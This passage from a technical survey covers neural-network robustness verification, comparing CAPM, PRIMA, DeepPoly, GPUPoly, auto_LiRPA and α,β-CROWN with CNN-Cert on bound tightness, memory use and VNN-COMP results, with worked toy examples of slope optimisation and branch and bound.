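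Bai et al. nevertheless report very good results. Their abstract gives 98% for CAPM, compared with 76% for PRIMA, 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for the older DeepZ, but doesn't name the setting. It also reports a 40-fold speed-up over PRIMA and a 20-fold speed-up over DeepPoly. These match the speed-ups in the conclusion for convBig, a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers and about 2.5 million parameters, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0006. If this radius refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, it is less than a fifth of a grey level.

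The advantage doesn't carry over to MNIST:

| MNIST network, ordinary training | Radius | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convSmall | 0.03 | 65% | 40% | 79% |
| convMed | 0.01 | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| convBig | 0.01 | 73% | 86% | 86% |

PRIMA verifies at least as many images as CAPM in all nine MNIST settings that Bai et al. tested, though it takes 3 to 200 times as long. CAPM's large lead on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due as much to weaknesses in the baselines there as to CAPM itself. One possible weakness is DeepPoly's rule for ties. If it gives a poor lower plane in many windows, even a chain of ReLUs can be tighter.

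Bai et al. didn't compare CAPM with Ti-Lin or MaxLin. The closest evidence comes from the Ti-Lin paper, which rewrote pooled networks as ReLU networks and ran them through two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and ERAN. On the Conv MaxPool network at a radius of 0.008, certified accuracy in α,β-CROWN was 56.8% with the rewriting and 65.4% with Ti-Lin's planes. In ERAN, it was 7.4% with the rewriting and 45.7% with the planes. Rewriting was also slower, since one 2-by-2 pool becomes three extra ReLU layers. These verifiers don't have CAPM's shortcut for the ranges, so the test doesn't show how CAPM would compare, but it gives little reason to prefer rewriting pools as ReLUs to using a good plane.

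### The cost of bounding several neurons together

PRIMA, which certified the most images in the MNIST tests, uses a multi-neuron relaxation, which adds constraints on the outputs of several ReLUs at once instead of enclosing each one separately. In the one-dimensional example from the section on convolutions, bounding each ReLU with its own lines gave an upper bound of 2.0 on σ(h₁) + σ(h₂), whose true maximum is 1.5. A joint constraint on the two outputs can remove that error.

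The number of such constraints can grow exponentially in the worst case, and the verifier needs a linear or mixed-integer solver to use them. Bai et al. report that, on the large CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA took 6.5 days for 100 images, or about 94 minutes per image, while DeepPoly took three days. CAPM's 40-fold speed-up over PRIMA implies a little over two minutes per image.

The Ti-Lin paper tested Ti-Lin's planes both with ordinary ReLU lines and with multi-neuron constraints. The constraints increased certified accuracy on only 3 of 13 image networks. On the eight-layer MNIST network, certified accuracy stayed at 77.8%, while the time per image rose from 42 seconds to about six minutes. The solvers had a limit of 180 seconds, so they may have run out of time on the larger networks.

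Where multi-neuron constraints helped, they sometimes raised certified accuracy more than Ti-Lin's planes did and sometimes less, but they always took far more time. On the Conv MaxPool network for MNIST, replacing DeepPoly's planes with Ti-Lin's raised certified accuracy from 39.5% to 53.1% and the time per image from 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. Adding the constraints raised accuracy to 58.0% and the time to about 42 seconds. On ConvNet MaxPool, another MNIST network, Ti-Lin's planes added 1.1 percentage points to DeepPoly's result and the constraints added another 2.1. On the eight-layer CIFAR network, each added 8.3 points, which is one image out of 12.

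## Convolutional structure in later verifiers

CNN-Cert ran on a CPU. Two systems from 2020 computed the same kind of bound on GPUs, which let them handle much larger networks. GPUPoly, by Müller and colleagues, stores only the coefficients inside each neuron's window. The library auto_LiRPA works on networks of any architecture and gained a memory-saving mode for convolutions a few months after its release. Müller and colleagues cite CNN-Cert only in a list of earlier verifiers, and the auto_LiRPA paper doesn't cite it.

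### Dependence sets in GPUPoly

GPUPoly, by Müller and colleagues, computes the same bounds as DeepPoly. They define a neuron's first dependence set as the neurons in the previous layer that feed into it. The second set contains the neurons that feed into those, and so on back to the image. In a convolutional network, each set is a block that spans all channels, like CNN-Cert's window, and grows in the same way.

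These blocks have a fixed size and predictable positions, so GPUPoly stores each neuron's coefficients as one row of a dense matrix. The CPU version of DeepPoly stores an index with every coefficient, which suits a GPU badly because GPUs are fastest when many threads do the same operation on neighbouring numbers.

GPUPoly's backward step is also the same as CNN-Cert's. GPUPoly handles the rows and the channels of the earlier layer in parallel, and the positions inside the window one after another.

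The GPU changes which resource runs out first. In the tests, the GPU had 16 GB of memory, while the computer around it had 512 GB. GPUPoly saves memory and time by dropping neurons early:

1. A quick interval pass gives every neuron a rough range.
2. If the range shows that a ReLU is always on or always off, its lines are already exact, so GPUPoly doesn't back-substitute for that neuron.
3. For the other neurons, it recomputes the range at intermediate layers and removes a row as soon as the range excludes zero.

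If the remaining rows still don't fit, GPUPoly processes them in chunks. None of this loosens the bounds, because a tighter range wouldn't improve lines that are already exact.

GPUPoly also guards against rounding errors, which could make a "proved" bound slightly wrong. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and always rounds outwards. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

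For a residual block, the first dependence set at the exit contains neurons from both branches. GPUPoly back-substitutes through each branch separately, aligns the two resulting windows of coefficients, which can differ in size, and adds them at the entrance of the block. CNN-Cert's formula A ∗ W + I does the same for an unchanged shortcut, whose window is a single neuron. GPUPoly also handles a shortcut with its own convolution.

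### Training mattered more than size

These 2020 results are outdated, but they show what determines the running time. All are for a single ℓ∞ radius, without bisection.

| CIFAR-10 network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Correctly classified | Verified | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
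| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The counts are out of 1,000 images. PGD training uses attacked images, while DiffAI optimises a certified bound during training. The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of neurons, but their median times differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Müller and colleagues explain that few ReLUs are uncertain in a network trained for certification, so GPUPoly can drop most rows early. The 34.5-millisecond figure in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to a network that is easy to verify and classifies about 36% of the images correctly.

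GPUPoly took 0.27 seconds per image on ConvSuper, an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 88,000 neurons. CNN-Cert took 430 seconds on a plain network of similar size, or about 29 seconds per bisection step. This suggests that GPUPoly is about 100 times faster, though the networks and the hardware differ.

The comparison with DeepPoly on a CPU is more direct because both methods compute the same bounds. The median runtimes imply speed-ups of about 900- to 1,900-fold on three ordinarily trained networks, although the paper's text reports up to 250-fold. On networks trained with DiffAI, the speed-up reached 68,000-fold.

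### Transposed convolution in auto_LiRPA

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, which gives each type of operation its own backward rule. For a convolution, that rule is a transposed convolution, which places a scaled copy of the filter at each output position and adds the copies where they overlap.

The earlier one-dimensional example used the filter (1, −1) and had coefficients 0.75 and 0.5 on two hidden neurons. The first coefficient contributes (0.75, −0.75, 0) to the three inputs, and the second contributes (0, 0.5, −0.5). Their sum is (0.75, −0.25, −0.5), the same result as before. CNN-Cert's step from A to A′ is this operation in different notation.

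Training software uses the same operation to compute gradients, so fast GPU routines for it already exist. But training needs the gradient of only one number, the loss, whereas a verifier needs a separate set of coefficients for every neuron it bounds.

### From blocks to any network graph

CNN-Cert has a formula for each kind of block. Xu and colleagues instead treat the network as a graph whose nodes are operations. The algorithm starts at the output and applies one backward rule at a time. Each node has a counter for the unprocessed later nodes that use its output. The algorithm processes a node only when its counter reaches zero.

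This order matters when an output goes to several places, as in a residual block, because the algorithm has to add up all the contributions before it chooses a line. CNN-Cert merges the two routes of a residual block in the same way, but it needs a formula derived by hand. The graph algorithm also covers DenseNet, in which a layer's output feeds many later layers.

Back-substitution for every hidden neuron was too slow for training, so Xu and colleagues used intervals for the hidden layers and a backward pass only for the output. In their example with two hidden layers, intervals alone bound the output to [−56, 32]. Adding the backward pass narrows this to [−42, 24.3], while the true range is [−33, 18.9].

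This shortcut works best on networks trained for it. Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet and certified 15.9% of the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, though the network misclassified 72% of unperturbed images. That radius is more than ten times the average radius CNN-Cert certified on its ordinarily trained Tiny ImageNet network. But when Müller and colleagues tried the interval shortcut on ConvSuper, it verified none of 9,901 images, while GPUPoly verified 8,885. Ordinary networks need tight intermediate bounds, and windows save the most work in computing those.

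### When patches stop saving memory

In the 2020 paper, auto_LiRPA's coefficient matrix has a column for every neuron in the earlier layer, including those outside the window. Müller and colleagues report that such GPU implementations ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. auto_LiRPA's release notes for 31 October 2020 list a memory-efficient version for convolutional layers. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on the library, still offers both options. In its documentation of the verifier's settings, MathWorks describes "patches" as the efficient default and "matrix" as slower but compatible with more architectures.

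A patch, as the name suggests, is the block of coefficients inside one neuron's window. It saves memory only while the window is smaller than the layer. ResNet18 is a useful example because its layers shrink with depth. The usual CIFAR version has four stages, with layers 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons wide, and its neuron count matches the network in GPUPoly's tests. For neurons in the last convolution of each stage, the windows grow as follows:

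| Stage | Window widths on the way back | Where the window outgrows the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | nowhere |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 25 | nowhere |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 15, 17 | at 17, in a layer 16 wide |
| 4 | 3, 5 | at 5, in a layer 4 wide |

The network's first layer and the last convolution of stage 1 each have 65,536 neurons. A full coefficient matrix between them takes 17 GB at four bytes per entry, more than the memory of the GPU that Müller and colleagues used. Patches take only 1.4 GB, because the windows for that convolution are 9 wide. For the last convolution of stage 2, the full matrix takes 8.6 GB and patches take 4.4 GB, because the windows are now 23 wide in a layer 32 wide. In stages 3 and 4, patches soon take more memory than a full matrix, since part of each patch lies outside the layer.

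Patches help most in early layers, which are large and have small windows. CNN-Cert's coefficient tensors have the same limit. GPUPoly's other technique, dropping neurons whose ReLU is already exact, still works when the windows cover the whole layer.

### Better slopes and splitting into cases

α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds, which faster code doesn't do. It searches for better bounding lines and uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

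The toy network from the first section shows how both steps work. Its true minimum distortion is 1.5, but CNN-Cert's bounding lines certify at most 0.890. At radius 1, a lower line with slope a for the first ReLU gives this bound on the margin:

(a + 0.25)·x₁ + (a − 0.25)·x₂ + 0.25

Here x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1], so the lowest value is 0.25 − |a − 0.25|. The shared slope of 0.75 gives −0.25 and the adaptive slope of 1 gives −0.5. A slope of 0.25 gives +0.25, which certifies the radius. α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. In this network, the best slopes certify a radius of 1.140.

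To go further, the verifier can split on the second ReLU, whose input is h₂ = x₂ − x₁. At radius 1.25, x₁ is at least −0.25, and there are two cases:

- If h₂ ≤ 0, the score of class t is 0 and the margin is σ(h₁) + 1, which is at least 1.
- If h₂ ≥ 0, the score of t is exactly x₂ − x₁. With slope 1 for the first ReLU, the margin is at least (x₁ + x₂) + 1 − (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁ + 1, which is at least 0.5.

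Both are positive, so the radius is proved. At any larger radius ε, the second case gives 3 − 2ε, which stays positive until ε reaches the true minimum distortion of 1.5. One split closes the whole gap here, partly because each case can have its own slope, 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

Sometimes the verifier also has to use the condition that defines a case. Suppose it splits on the first ReLU instead, at radius 1. In the case h₁ ≥ 0, the bound becomes 1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.25, which falls to −0.5 at (0, −1). But h₁ is −1 there, so that point is outside this case. β-CROWN subtracts β·h₁ from the bound for some β ≥ 0, which keeps it valid wherever h₁ ≥ 0. With β = 0.75, the bound is 0.5x₁ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25.

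Older branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced the linear programs with backward linear bounds, which run well on GPUs. The number of cases can still double with every split, so the verifier may run out of time on large networks.

Optimised slopes also take up memory, because each hidden neuron that the verifier bounds can have its own slopes for all the earlier layers. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* include a setting that makes all neurons in a layer share one set, which saves memory on very large models but loosens the bounds slightly. The library still offers CNN-Cert's two kinds of ReLU line, as "same-slope" and "adaptive". According to the page, the adaptive rule gives the lower line slope 1 when the upper line's slope is greater than one, but that slope never exceeds one, and the threshold in CROWN's rule is one half.

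### Which networks verifiers handle in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools for the following year in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first, and CNN-Cert was not entered.

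α,β-CROWN's developers list convolutional layers, max and average pooling, residual connections and Transformers among the supported parts. They entered every benchmark in 2026, including ones named after CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and VGG16. VGG16 is a well-known image classifier with 13 convolutional and five max pooling layers, far larger than the pooled networks that Boopathy and colleagues tested.

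A tool may solve only some of the problems in a benchmark it enters. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so even the winner may have left many problems unsolved.

Besides slopes and splitting, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, extra constraints that can link several neurons and rule out combinations of values that no input produces. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver. Its GenBaB component extends splitting from ReLUs to other nonlinear functions.

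Max pooling still seems to be a weak point. auto_LiRPA has had optimised pooling bounds since July 2021, but in the Ti-Lin tests published in 2025, new bounding planes for pooling still raised α,β-CROWN's certified accuracy sharply. Splitting ReLUs, as α,β-CROWN does, can't fully make up for a loose bound on the pooling layer that follows them.

Rounding also remains a problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the limits exactly. If it did, but the network's output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic,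 but networks don't use it when they run.

### CNN-Cert's code as a test bed

The CNN-Cert repository has been archived and read-only since 22 July 2024. Boopathy and colleagues tested the code with TensorFlow 1.10 and 1.12, versions from 2018, and their set-up instructions use Python 3.6. Anyone who wants to certify a current network will probably find auto_LiRPA or α,β-CROWN easier to use.

The code has been more useful to researchers who design new relaxations. Wu and Zhang added their lines for S-shaped activations to it, and the Ti-Lin and MaxLin papers did the same with pooling planes. The repository includes trained networks and a bisection that turns any improvement in the bounds into a larger certified radius. It has no slope optimisation or branch and bound, so the effect of a better line is easy to isolate. However, a ranking found with this code may not hold in a verifier that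 splits ReLUs, as happened with Ti-Lin and MaxLin.
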